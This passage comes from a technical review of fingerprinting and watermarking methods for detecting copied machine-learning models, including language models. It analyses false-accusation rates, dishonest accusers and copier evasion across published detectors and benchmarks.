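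The detectors also have different weaknesses. Rotation combined with rescaling never changed CopyCop's ranking but changed GrOVe's for up to 48% of independent models. Adding 1 to every coordinate never changed GrOVe's ranking but changed CopyCop's for 2% to 21%, because q divides by the length of the embedding and a shift changes some lengths proportionally more than others. Replacing each coordinate with its exponential, which stretches distances very unevenly, changed CopyCop's ranking for 9% to 40% of independent models and GrOVe's for at most 27%.

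These percentages measure how often the ranking changed, not the FPR. The copier transforms only the copy, so the independent models' scores stay the same, and so does the FPR at any fixed threshold. The number of missed copies can change, but a change in ranking is a poor measure of it. Suppose GrOVe classifies 90% of a copy's nodes as similar before a shift and 30% afterwards, against 10% for an independent model. The copy still ranks higher, so the test records no change, but GrOVe now misses the copy because fewer than half of its nodes are classified as similar. The test also counts a change from the wrong order to the right one as a failure.

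Nandakumar and Chakrabarti cite the September 2023 version of the GrOVe paper, but do not say whether they ran the basic detector or the one trained on pruned copies. Training on pruned copies might help the detector handle shrunken embeddings, since pruning also shrinks them, but it would do little to help with rotated ones. The embeddings were also much shorter than in the GrOVe paper's experiments, with eight numbers instead of 256 on 11 of the 14 datasets. The comparison is good evidence that transformations can disrupt GrOVe, but it does not give the miss rate of either detector.

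### Other ways to ignore a transformation

Watermarks for embeddings face the same problem. *Are You Copying My Model?* (2023) compares a suspect service's embeddings with a secret target embedding, but this check fails if the copier reorders the coordinates. To fix this, the paper proposes asking the service to embed the target text and using the result as the reference. *RegionMarker* (2025) argues that such a check also works if the embeddings' length changes, because the reference changes in the same way.

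Zhang and colleagues instead undo the transformation. Their detector finds the rotation, scale and shift that best align the suspect's embeddings with the victim's, then measures the remaining distance. For the MobileNet copy, alignment reduced the distance from 329.24 to 0.29. The detector then tests whether the suspect is significantly closer to the victim than to three reference models. But it aligns the suspect only with the victim, which biases the comparison toward the victim even when the suspect is independent, and Zhang and colleagues report test results only for stolen models. The detector also needs many inputs, since it missed the copies on all four text datasets with 1,000 inputs and detected them with 2,000.

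*CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2026) uses mutual information, which measures how much one model's embeddings reveal about another's. Invertible transformations do not change its exact value, but CREDIT has to estimate that value from samples. CREDIT calculates its threshold from a formula, so the verifier needs no example models. However, the owner has to add noise to the victim's embeddings before release, which reduced one image classifier's accuracy from 95.70% to 94.67%. CREDIT had a perfect AUC on CIFAR-10, but its independent models are by definition trained on unrelated data, which makes them easy to recognize as not stolen.

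### Invariance or training on variants

Training on modified copies works only for modifications that the verifier knows and can reproduce. Training the detector on a new modification can move its decision boundary, so the verifier has to measure the false positive rate again each time.

An invariant detector such as CopyCop needs no modified copies. Its threshold depends only on independent models, so protecting against one more rotation cannot raise the FPR. But it relies on mathematical assumptions about what copiers will do. CopyCop's theory assumes that the copy's output depends only on its imitation of the victim's embedding. A copier could violate this by appending the output of an unrelated network, which customers could ignore. In the worked example, appending the independent model's two numbers to the rotated copy's embedding raises the copy's β from 0.025 to 0.47 without reducing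 its accuracy. In their tests, Nandakumar and Chakrabarti lengthened the copy's embeddings only by transforming them.

The CopyCop paper considers a copier who adds noise, and argues that this would reduce accuracy and that the copier wouldn't know how much noise was enough. But a copier can train a few independent models, run CopyCop on them and estimate the threshold. The necessary noise might also be small, because the detector tests for very small movements. If each reading of the victim's embedding in the example contained random noise equal to 2% of the embedding's length, β would rise from 0.025 to about 0.33.

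Invariance can also cause false positives from the start, because it discards information that could clear an innocent developer. GrOVe can recognize an independent model because the model stores similar information in different coordinates. A detector that ignores rotation cannot use that difference and needs another. CopyCop's high AUCs suggest that stationary points often provide one, but without a false positive rate, there is no way to estimate how many developers it would wrongly accuse.

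A verifier could run both kinds of detector and accuse a suspect if either one flags it. This would catch more copies but could also produce more false positives. To keep the combined FPR below 5% with 95% confidence, the verifier could keep each detector's FPR below 2.5% with 97.5% confidence. The Neyman–Pearson procedure would then need at least 146 held-back independent models instead of 59.

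## Independent models mistaken for copies

A detector's false-positive rate (FPR) depends heavily on which independent models researchers use to measure it. A model built for a different task on different data is easy to recognize as independent, but an owner has little reason to accuse its developer. Owners are more likely to suspect a competitor whose model performs the same task about as well, and such a model may resemble the owner's without being a copy.

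### Which models are hardest to clear

An independent model can be hard to tell from a copy if it shares the victim's training data, architecture or pre-trained base, or has similar accuracy. GrOVe was tested on independent models that shared the victim's training data, which Waheed and colleagues call the worst case for false accusations, and whose average accuracy was within 1.3 points of the victim's on all six graphs. But only a third of these models had the victim's architecture, and the published FPRs are averages over all of them. The basic detector's FPR on Amazon was 3.4% overall, and would be about 10% for models with the victim's architecture if every false accusation was against one of them.

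GrOVe's tests do not include independent models fine-tuned from the same base, although many developers start from a public pre-trained model and fine-tune it on their own data. Two models with the same base start from identical weights. Unlike models trained from different random weights, they would probably keep many embedding coordinates in common, so GrOVe might mistake one for a copy of the other.

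Easy cases can hide a high error rate on hard ones. Suppose a test includes 90 easy independent models, all of which the detector clears, and 10 hard ones, three of which it flags as copies. The overall false positive rate is 3%, but the rate for the hard models is 30%.

A different test set can also reveal errors that the original test missed. MetaV flagged no independent models in its own evaluation, but it flagged 4.8% when Shao and colleagues ran it on 144 independent cases. IPGuard flagged 30.6%. Among three methods that compare outputs on test images, ModelDiff flagged 4.0%, Zest 7.6% and SAC 39.6%. The cases could have been harder. They came from four source models, which combined two architectures with two image collections, so no independent model shared both its data and its architecture with the victim.

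### How dataset inference passed an easy test

Dataset inference, the test for stolen training data, estimates how far an image is from the suspect model's decision boundary by adding more and more noise until the model's prediction changes. A small model trained on distances measured on the victim model converts the suspect's distances into scores. If private images score significantly higher than public ones, the test classifies the suspect as stolen.

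In the original evaluation on CIFAR-10, the 50,000 training images were private and the 10,000 test images were public. The independent model was trained on those same public images. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, replaced this with a harder case. They split the private images into two halves, trained the victim on one and a new independent model on the other, and used 10 private images for each verdict:

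| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Score gap, private minus public | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | First half of the private images | 87% | 1.62 | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| New independent model | Second half of the private images | 87% | 1.14 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Original independent model | Public images | 64% | −0.29 | 0.46 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if private and public images really scored alike. The new independent model had never seen the victim's images or queried the victim, so flagging it is a mistake whether the dispute is about the data or the model. On CIFAR-100, the evidence against the independent model was weaker (a gap of 0.32 and a p-value of about 0.01), but the test still flagged it as stolen.

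The original independent model was easy to recognize as independent because it was much less accurate than the victim and had trained on the public images, which pushed its decision boundary away from them and narrowed or reversed the gap. But when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained networks on separate halves of CIFAR-10, dataset inference flagged them as copies of one another. Low accuracy alone does not guarantee a correct verdict, since the test also flagged (p = 10⁻²¹) a network that had trained on very noisy images and was only 63.5% accurate.

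Szyller and colleagues also analysed a simplified linear classifier. If the victim has m training examples, each with D features of pure noise, and the owner reveals k of the examples, the probability of falsely accusing an independent model is about

1 − Φ( √(kD) / (2√(2m)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For m = 50,000 and D = 10, this is 49% with 10 examples and still 31% with 10,000. Revealing more private data should therefore help, but slowly. In their experiments with real networks, it made matters worse: as the number of private images rose to 100, the false accusation became more statistically significant. They argue that two nonlinear networks trained on data from the same distribution have similar distances to their boundaries, so extra images only measure a misleading gap more precisely.

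Two fixes failed. Adding some of the independent developer's images to the public examples left the p-value at 10⁻¹¹, and using a larger scoring model left it at 10⁻⁷. Neither fix gave the scoring model examples of how independent models respond. Szyller and colleagues suggest using many independent models but did not test the idea. The problem could arise in practice, for instance when two firms buy data from the same vendor.

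### When the accuser chooses the inputs

No one cheats in those experiments, but a dishonest accuser who is allowed to choose the test inputs can raise the risk much further. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 16 ownership schemes and attacked six: four watermarks (Adi et al., Li et al., EWE and DAWN) and two fingerprints (conferrable examples and dataset inference).

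The accuser registers a model and its test inputs before the suspect model exists, so timestamps offer no protection. The accuser knows nothing about the suspect's weights or design but has data from the same distribution as the suspect's training data. The accuser departs from the scheme by registering inputs on which separately trained models tend to make the same mistake. For dataset inference, the accuser manipulates the supposedly private examples instead.

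Success depends on the verifier's threshold. Liu and colleagues considered the highest score among the verifier's own independent models, the lowest score among its example copies, and a compromise between them. For conferrable examples, the scores were:

| Images | Highest independent model, honest inputs | Compromise threshold | Lowest copy, honest inputs | Independent suspect, dishonest inputs |
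|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28% | 57.5% | 87% | 94.3% to 99.0% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 14% | 30% | 46% | 72.6% to 93.7% |
| CelebA faces | 21% | 28.5% | 36% | 68.4% |

The suspect in the last row was the commercial model behind Amazon's Rekognition service. With dishonest inputs, these independent models matched the accuser's answers more often than a real copy did with honest inputs.

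At the compromise threshold, the false claims succeeded against all six schemes on all three image collections. At the strictest threshold, they failed only against the watermark by Li and others on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and against DAWN on CIFAR-10 when the suspect model shared neither architecture nor training data with the accuser's model.

False claims were easier when the suspect resembled the accuser's model. On ImageNet, the score against conferrable examples was 72.6% when the suspect differed in both data and architecture, 84.6% when it shared the data, and 93.7% when it shared the architecture. At the compromise threshold on CIFAR-10, an accuser's model with only 75.0% accuracy was enough to claim a suspect with 86.3% accuracy.

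### Taking the choice away from the accuser

The most direct remedy is for the verifier to choose the inputs, as GrOVe does. Waheed and colleagues conclude that GrOVe is immune to attacks in which the accuser crafts the fingerprint. This is a good defense against an accuser who can manipulate only the inputs, but the accuser also supplies the victim model. Liu and colleagues warn that a dishonest accuser could manipulate a model as well as its test inputs. Waheed and colleagues did not test GrOVe against a victim model designed to resemble other people's models.

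Letting the verifier choose the inputs also does not reduce honest errors. GrOVe wrongly flagged models with unfamiliar architectures as copies without any manipulation by an accuser.

Liu and colleagues discuss several other remedies:

- The verifier can run the accuser's inputs on independent models of its own and reject the claim if the test flags all of them. An accuser might learn about those models through repeated disputes, so the verifier would have to limit claims or charge for them.
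- The accuser can prove cryptographically that it followed the procedure. For a fingerprint, the proof would have to cover the training of the accuser's model, which would be extremely expensive. For the watermarks and dataset inference, the accuser could manipulate the data before the proof begins.
- Innocent developers can use adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the false-claim score from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered the suspect's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long.

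The last remedy puts the burden of preventing false claims on innocent developers. It also conflicts with catching copies, because adversarial training hid copies from the conferrable-examples fingerprint. Szyller and colleagues also used it to hide models trained on stolen data from dataset inference, which lowered accuracy by 6 to 13 points.

### Registering the expected answer in advance

FIT-Print, by Shao and colleagues, lets the owner choose the inputs but requires the victim model's responses to encode a 256-bit target that the owner has registered, such as a small black-and-white logo. The owner adjusts a set of images until the responses match the target. In one version, each bit records whether the model's outputs for an adjusted image and its original are similar enough, and in the other, whether hiding one patch of an image raises or lowers the model's confidence.

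The verifier sends the images to the suspect model and counts the wrong bits. The suspect counts as a copy if the share of wrong bits is below a threshold τ, which for k bits satisfies

Σ from d = 0 to ⌊τk⌋ of C(k, d) · (1/2)ᵏ ≤ κ

The left side is the probability that k fair coin tosses would match the target this closely. With 256 bits and κ set to one in a billion, τ is 0.316, so a suspect model can have up to 80 wrong bits and still count as a copy.

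Both versions caught all 48 copies, including fine-tuned, pruned and extracted ones, and flagged none of the 144 independent cases. If those cases were unrelated to each other, the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate would be 2.1%. But they involve only 12 pairings of a victim with a different source model, and counting each pairing once gives a bound of 22%.

The one-in-a-billion figure holds only if an independent model's bits behave like separate coin tosses. This assumption looked plausible on average when the verifier could see the models' full outputs, because independent models got roughly half the bits wrong. When the verifier saw only the top label, they got 36.9% wrong in one version and 39.9% in the other. At 36.9%, an average independent model was about 14 bits from being flagged as a copy. The coin-toss calculation therefore no longer describes FIT-Print's false-positive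 risk, although FIT-Print still made no errors in this test, which left out copies adapted to new tasks.

Shao and colleagues also simulated an accuser who adjusts the images on several independent models so that those models produce the target too. The error rates of other independent models barely changed and stayed above the threshold. By contrast, a simpler attack on ModelDiff cut the distance between the victim and an independent dog-breed classifier from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for copies. The evidence that FIT-Print resists such attacks is experimental, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof.

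### Subtracting what independent models share

Holmes, by Zhu and colleagues, addresses honest error in fine-tuned image models. Two models for the same task agree on much simply because both are good at it. Holmes tries to remove this shared part before a classifier decides:

1. The owner selects the 10% of training images that the victim learned best, since they should carry the most distinctive traces of its training.
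2. The owner fine-tunes a version of the victim with deliberately wrong labels on marked versions of those images. This disrupted model should keep the victim's general skill but lose the distinctive traces.
3. The owner fine-tunes an independent model from the victim's base, leaving out the best-learned half of the training data.
4. For each selected image, the owner subtracts the disrupted model's output from the victim's and labels the result "copy". The owner does the same with the independent model's output and labels the result "independent". A small classifier learns to separate the two.
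5. To judge a suspect, the owner subtracts the disrupted model's output from the suspect's on 100 images, classifies the results and tests whether "copy" significantly outweighs "independent".

At a significance level of 1%, Holmes detected all six kinds of stolen model on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and did not flag the independent model on either. Dataset inference flagged both independent models as stolen. On ImageNet, its score gap for the independent model was 0.54, the same as for a direct copy of the victim model.

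The classifier need not be right about every image. Zhu and colleagues prove that m images support an accusation if the share R that it classifies as "copy" satisfies

√(m − 1) · (R − β − τ) > t · √(R(1 − R))

Here β is an assumed upper limit on the probability of an "independent" result, τ is an extra margin the owner chooses, and t is the critical value from Student's t-distribution. If β + τ is 0.5 and the significance level is 1%, R must exceed 84% with 10 images, 62% with 100 and 54% with 1,000.

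The 1% significance level accounts for chance in the choice of images, but not in the choice of independent models. If an unusual independent model looks like a copy on 60% of all images, testing more images makes a false accusation more likely. The significance level therefore does not replace calibration on independent models.

The published tests of Holmes include few independent models. The main experiments used one for each image collection, and each differed from the victim in both architecture and training data. Trials with other architectures bring the total to five. Holmes judged all five correctly, but that result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 45%. Zhu and colleagues do not describe any of the five as sharing the victim's exact base and data.

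Some results were also close, such as the CIFAR-10 score gaps of 0.05 for a copy trained only on the victim's labels and −0.03 for the independent model. Holmes flagged that independent model as a copy when Zhu and colleagues removed either the disrupted model or the independent training example, or when they selected the worst-learned images instead of the best-learned ones.

### Does catching more modified copies make false accusation easier?

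Training a detector on modified copies increases false positives if the verifier lowers the threshold to catch those copies. Liu and colleagues' strictest threshold is the lowest score among the verifier's example copies, so adding a more heavily modified copy can lower it but never raise it. For the watermark by Li and others on CIFAR-10, the example copies scored 100%, which blocked a false claim that scored 94.3%. Adding one modified copy with a score of 94% would have let the claim through. The example copies in that experiment were all made with a method that produces models very similar to the original, so the published thresholds are probably stricter than a verifier could use against determined copiers.

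A detector with a fixed threshold does not necessarily behave this way. GrOVe's average FPR fell after training on pruned copies, although that test covered only honest error on unpruned independent models. FIT-Print's threshold depends on the length of the target, so adding modified copies does not change it. When Shao and colleagues used eight modified copies instead of five to adjust the images, the copies' error rates fell, but the researchers did not report the effect on independent models.

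Holmes comes closer to testing a modified independent model. Its pruning results include an independent model, apparently pruned in the same way as the copies, which had a p-value of 0.12 and was not flagged as a copy. Two of the pruned copies had p-values of about 0.01, right at the detection threshold, so even a slightly stricter threshold would probably have missed them.

None of these papers measures the trade-off directly. That would require retraining one detector on a growing range of modified copies and testing it each time on the same independent models. These would need to include pruned models and models that share the victim's data, architecture and base model. Repeating the test with a dishonest accuser would show whether robustness to modified copies also makes deliberate false claims easier.

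## The same trade-off in detectors for large language models

Training independent large language models to test a detector would cost too much, so researchers measure false positives on models that other developers have published. Most of these models descend from a few originals.

### What changes with language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore answer the same question differently, so a difference between two answers doesn't prove they came from different models. Some services reveal the probabilities, but many return only text. With only text, a detector has to average over repeated answers, so its accuracy depends on how many queries the verifier can make.

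Fine-tuning is also a common way to modify a copied language model. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 or 8 instead of 16. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. All three usually keep much of what the victim model learned. A copier can also alter the model's answers without changing its weights, by adding a system prompt (standing instructions), supplying retrieved documents or changing how the model samples tokens.

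Many developers start from the same few base models, such as Llama, Qwen or Mistral. A hundred public models may therefore come from only five base models, which makes them much weaker evidence about the false positive rate than a hundred unrelated models. Shared bases also complicate accusations. If two companies each fine-tune Llama, a detector of Llama's descendants would flag both models. That is correct if the question is whether they derive from Llama, but wrong if one company is accusing the other of copying its model.

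### A threshold from 13 unrelated models

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, set their threshold using public models. Their detector, LLMPrint, uses 300 prompts that ask for a random word. Each prompt has its own pair of words from one category, such as two animals, and ends in a string of tokens that the owner adjusts until the victim slightly prefers the first word. If z₊ and z₋ are the victim's scores for the two words, the owner minimizes

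−log σ(z₊ − z₋) + α · |z₊ − z₋| + β · max(0, log Σ exp(zₖ) − z₊)

where σ squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1 and k runs over all other tokens. The first term favours the first word. The second keeps the preference slight, so that an independent model is less likely to share it. The third makes other tokens unlikely, so that a small modification doesn't push both words out of contention. As with AnaFP's stretching factor, the settings trade one error for the other: a very small α raises the FPR, and a very large one makes the detector miss more copies.

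To test a suspect, the verifier records a bit for each prompt, which is 1 if the model prefers the first word. The test statistic is the share of bits on which the suspect and the victim agree:

A = (1/n) · Σ 1[ suspect's bit j = victim's bit j ]

The suspect counts as a copy if A ≥ μ + 1.64s, where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of A for 13 unrelated public models, including GPT-2, Falcon 3 and several versions of Gemma and Qwen.

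If the service reveals probabilities, the verifier can read each bit directly. Otherwise, it sends every prompt 100 times and counts the two words, which takes 30,000 queries per suspect. The counts can still give the wrong bit. If a copy gives one word 30% of the time and the other 25%, the less likely word will appear more often in about 23% of 100-sample runs and about 8% of 400-sample runs.

The tests covered 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantized models descended from five bases released in 2024 and 2025. With access to text only, the error rates were:

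| Victim | Fine-tuned copies missed | Quantized copies missed | FPR, fine-tuned independent models | FPR, quantized independent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.6% of 90 | 16.7% of 24 | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 10.7% of 103 | 1.6% of 64 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.2% of 48 | 18.8% of 69 | 1.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3.9% of 102 | 11.1% of 63 | 0% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 13.3% of 120 | 10.0% of 10 | 0% | 0% |

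Overall, LLMPrint missed about 8% of fine-tuned copies and 11% of quantized ones. With access to probabilities, it missed about 5% and 7%. In a separate test with Llama-3-8B, LLMPrint missed six of 70 merged models. For two larger victims, GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-14B, it missed between 7% and 11% of copies from text alone and flagged no independent models.

These tests fill a gap in GrOVe's because the independent models had also been fine-tuned or quantized, so LLMPrint can't have succeeded merely by recognizing modification. But the independent models for each victim in the table descended from only four other bases. If all descendants of a base received the same verdict, finding no false positives across four bases would be compatible with a true FPR of up to 53%. The real uncertainty is smaller because descendants of a base differ, but it is still much larger than it would be with hundreds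 of unrelated models.

### How reliable is that threshold?

A threshold of 1.64 standard deviations above the mean should give an FPR of 5% if the scores follow a bell curve whose mean and spread are known. Thirteen models provide only estimates of the mean and spread, so the FPR for a new model whose score follows the same curve would average about 7%. To be 95% confident of an FPR below 5%, the verifier would need a threshold about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, which would miss more copies.

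The measured FPRs were mostly far below 5%. This suggests that the 13 calibration models agreed with the victims more often, or varied more, than the independent models in the test, which made the threshold stricter than intended. The stricter threshold reduced false accusations in this test, but the low FPRs may not hold for other suspects. When Hu and colleagues doubled the number of queries per prompt to 200 for Llama-3-8B, the detector caught almost no additional copies and the FPR rose to 9.3%, which they attribute to chance agreement. A verifier should therefore fix the number of queries before testing a suspect and calibrate the threshold with that number.

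Hu and colleagues found an extreme case of the trade-off when they built the prompts around a single word instead of a pair. The detector caught 98.9% of Llama's copies but also wrongly flagged 86.3% of independent models.

Hu and colleagues argue that LLMPrint missed these copies because fine-tuning or quantization had badly damaged them. This fits Mistral, whose missed copies had lost an average of 22 percentage points on the worst of three benchmarks. It is less convincing for DeepSeek's model, where the average loss was 6 points, close to the five-point loss commonly allowed in earlier work. They give no figures for the copies that LLMPrint caught, so it is unclear how much more damaged the missed ones were.

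Deliberate evasion was more effective. A copier who knew the secret prompts escaped detection every time. One who knew the method and its settings, but not the word pairs, escaped 83% of the time by training the copy against prompts of the same kind. Hu and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a copier to know this much, but they published the instruction, the optimization settings and the word categories, so an owner who wants to keep these secret would have to change them.

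### How many planted fingerprints to check

An owner who watermarks a language model can plant many prearranged answers, which researchers often call fingerprints. The number of fingerprints the verifier checks affects both the false-positive and false-negative rates.

Suppose that a modified copy still gives each planted answer with a probability of 50%, and that an independent model gives it by chance with a probability of 5%. If the answers are unrelated, the error rates are:

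| Fingerprints checked | Matches needed | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 22.6% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| 20 | 1 | 64.2% | 0.0001% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

If one match is enough for an accusation, checking more fingerprints catches more copies but also flags more independent models. Raising the required number of matches along with the number checked can reduce both missed copies and false accusations. The improvement will probably be smaller in practice, because fine-tuning that erases one planted answer may erase many others.

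Checking more fingerprints takes more queries and can also leave fewer fingerprints for later disputes. If the owner reveals fingerprints to prove a claim, other copiers can block the queries that use them. An owner who expects several disputes therefore needs enough fingerprints to use a fresh set each time.

### A detector trained on public variants

In *DuFFin*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) come closer to GrOVe's approach by training on modified copies. Making these copies would have been expensive, so they collected models that companies and individuals had already fine-tuned or quantized and published. Their main collection has nine variants each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1.

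The trained part of DuFFin sends each model questions about safety, mathematics and common sense. Like the image-model detector by Peng and colleagues, it uses an encoder that learns to place copies near the victim and independent models far from it. The encoder has about 220 million parameters, and its training maximizes the sum of

log( exp(f · f₊ / T) / Σ exp(f · f₋ / T) )

where f is the victim's vector, f₊ a copy's, f₋ an independent model's, and T a constant that controls how strongly the closest independent models count. A variant of Qwen serves as a copy when Qwen is the victim and as an independent model when Llama is. Each public model can therefore supply both kinds of example, which is how Yan and colleagues manage without training any language models.

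DuFFin also has an untrained part, which compares the models' answers to multiple-choice questions from fields such as law and chemistry. The AUCs for the two parts and their combination were:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Multiple-choice answers | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Both combined | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Most of the success on Llama came from the part that needed no modified copies. Yan and colleagues weighted the two parts to maximize the AUC for these same three victims, so the combined scores are probably somewhat inflated.

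They split the 27 variants into three groups, trained on two and tested on the third. This held out individual models but not kinds of modification, because every training set included fine-tuned, preference-trained and quantized variants. The encoder had also seen other variants of every victim and every independent base in the test. With Llama-3.2-3B, a victim absent from training, the combined detector had an AUC of 1.0, but this test included only two copies.

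Paraphrasing the questions and answers lowered the combined AUC from 0.99 to 0.90 for both Llama and Mistral. When a copier obtained some of the secret questions and fine-tuned on them, the trained encoder's AUC on Llama fell from 0.71 to as low as 0.60.

DuFFin does not report a false-positive rate at any threshold. It also does not compare its encoder with one trained only on unmodified models, so the experiment can't show whether training on variants raised or lowered false accusations.

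### Comparing methods at the same false-positive rate

*SoK: Large Language Model Copyright Auditing via Fingerprinting* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeaFBench, a benchmark that measures how many copies each method catches at an FPR of 1%. Its 149 model instances descend from seven base models, which date from 2023 and 2024 and have 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. Some instances have altered weights, and others have different prompts or sampling settings. Comparing each instance with 13 possible victims gives 1,937 pairs.

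Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, later added a new method and tested a trained detector on the same benchmark. SetPrint swaps neighbouring letters in a few words of a query and measures how the model's answer changes. It turns the answers into embeddings and averages ten for each query to reduce sampling noise. If rᵢ is the normalized change caused by alteration i, and r̄ the average over all K alterations, the score for a victim V and suspect S is

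(1/K) · Σ (rᵢ(V) − r̄(V)) · (rᵢ(S) − r̄(S))

Subtracting the average removes a model's general reaction to misspelled queries and leaves its reaction to each particular misspelling. The whole test uses 200 answers per model.

The published results include:

| Method | What it examines | AUC | Copies missed at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Spread of the weights in each layer | 0.995 | 0.8% |
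| HuRef | Combinations of weights | 0.994 | 5.7% |
| REEF | Internal activations | 0.896 | 36.6% |
| LLM DNA with a trained classifier | Text | 0.806 | 70.8% |
| SetPrint | Text | 0.776 | 59.7% |
| ZeroPrint | Text | 0.720 | 63.4% |
| TRAP | Text | 0.712 | 77.3% |
| MET | Text | 0.654 | 64.4% |
| LLMmap, also trained | Text | 0.632 | 74.7% |

A verifier with access to the weights can find nearly all of these copies, but every method that uses text alone misses more than half of them at a false positive rate of 1%.

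The trained classifier had a higher AUC than SetPrint, so it separated copies from independent models better on average. But it did worse at the strict thresholds that an accusation would require, catching only 29% of copies at an FPR of 1%, while SetPrint caught 40%. The two methods also use different measurements, so training may not be the cause of the difference. Han and colleagues don't say which models the classifier was trained on.

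*SELF* (2025), a method that examines weights, is another example of how detectors with similar AUCs can differ at a low FPR. On a 65-model subset of LeaFBench, *SELF* reports an AUC of 0.986 for its own method and 0.987 for a version of HuRef. At an FPR of 1%, however, SELF missed 2.1% of copies and HuRef missed 11.2%.

These comparisons are fairer than most, but they have limits. The score at an FPR of 1% uses the threshold that gave that rate on the test models, which a verifier could not have known in advance. If the models were evenly divided among the seven bases, an FPR of 1% would mean about 17 false positives, and these could all come from one or two pairs of similar bases. Results also vary between laboratories. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which introduced ZeroPrint, is by some of the researchers behind LeaFBench. When Han and colleagues ran ZeroPrint themselves, it missed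 68.0% of copies instead of 63.4%.

Neither set of results includes LLMPrint, which did much better in its own tests. LLMPrint uses 150 times as many queries as SetPrint and needs the victim's weights to build its prompts. LeaFBench also includes system prompts and retrieved documents, which LLMPrint's main tests did not. Running LLMPrint on LeaFBench would show how much of its advantage comes from the method rather than from easier suspects.

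### Merged and pruned copies

Merging makes it hard to define a copy. If a developer averages two models with the same architecture, the new weights are

(1 − s) · (other model's weights) + s · (victim's weights)

where s is the victim's share. At s = 1, the result is the victim, and at s = 0 it is entirely independent. In between, the developer can make the victim's contribution as small as they like. Training a detector to flag every merged model, however small the share, would therefore mean labelling models as copies that are almost identical to independent ones.

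SELF's main failures on LeaFBench involved a merged model that contained very little of TinyLlama, and the competing methods missed it too. A verifier could lower the threshold to catch this model, but would first have to decide whether so small a contribution justifies an accusation.

Pruning poses a similar problem for the method in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026). The method compares a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, and uses the direction of the average difference as a fingerprint. In the main test, it identified the correct base model out of six for all 76 fine-tuned, quantized and merged models. But the method had to choose one of the six, so it could not return a verdict of "independent".

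Xu and Sheng propose a similarity threshold of 0.2 for suspect models that may be unrelated to any known base. They compared several descendants of Llama-3.1-8B with a quantized version of it, which was nearly identical to the original. The similarity was 0.73 for a fine-tuned model and 0.77 for a merged one, but only 0.30 for a pruned one. Independent models scored below 0.1. The threshold therefore separates the tested descendants from the independent models, but heavier pruning could bring a copy below it.

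Xu and Sheng chose the threshold of 0.2 after seeing the gap between copies and independent models. At that threshold, the detector flagged none of the eight independent models as copies. Even if the threshold had been fixed beforehand, no false positives among eight models would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 31%.

### Reusing weights and learning from answers

A distilled language model often has two ancestors, the public base model it started from and the model whose answers it was trained on. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, started from the weights of Qwen2.5-14B and was trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. A detector of reused weights should link it to Qwen, but an owner worried about extraction needs a detector that links it to R1.

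Yan and colleagues tested only the link to Qwen, which DuFFin detected with an AUC of 1.0. The test showed only that Qwen remained recognizable after fine-tuning on another model's answers, though they present the result as evidence of resistance to distillation.

LeaFBench seems to have the same limitation. HuRef and PDF both had a perfect AUC on its distilled copies, which would be very surprising unless those copies had inherited the victims' weights. The four text-based methods in the original benchmark were close to chance on the same copies, with AUCs from 0.52 to 0.57.

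The benchmark's definition also excludes pure extraction, in which a model learns only from the victim's answers. Shao, Li and colleagues count a model as derived from another if it inherits a substantial portion of the other's learned parameters. Under a literal reading of that definition, an extracted model is independent, and flagging it would be a false positive. The low error rates of weight-based methods therefore don't apply to copiers who only query a model. LiteGuard's weak results on distilled copies outside language modelling suggest that detecting this kind of copying may be much harder.

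### Public accusations

Fingerprinting has already contributed to public accusations of copying. Shao, Li and colleagues report that it helped to reveal that a student group at Stanford had plagiarized MiniCPM, an openly available model. They also mention studies from 2025 suggesting that a well-known open-source mixture-of-experts model may have been built on Qwen-2.5.

The studies behind the Qwen accusation compared the models' weights. One introduced PDF, which compares how widely the weights vary from layer to layer, and another looked for a mathematical transformation that turns one model's weights into the other's. Neither method trains a classifier on modified copies. PDF's later result on LeaFBench is evidence that it is generally reliable, but doesn't settle the accusation, because the benchmark's independent models may not include one as similar to Qwen as the accused model is.

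No one appears to have used a detector trained on modified copies to support a public accusation that a language model was copied. Accusers with access to the weights have had more accurate methods. For models that can only be queried, accusers have used other evidence. Anthropic's 2026 accusations of distillation, for example, concerned millions of exchanges through fraudulent accounts. Records of such exchanges can show that someone collected a model's answers, but linking those answers to a particular finished model requires further evidence.
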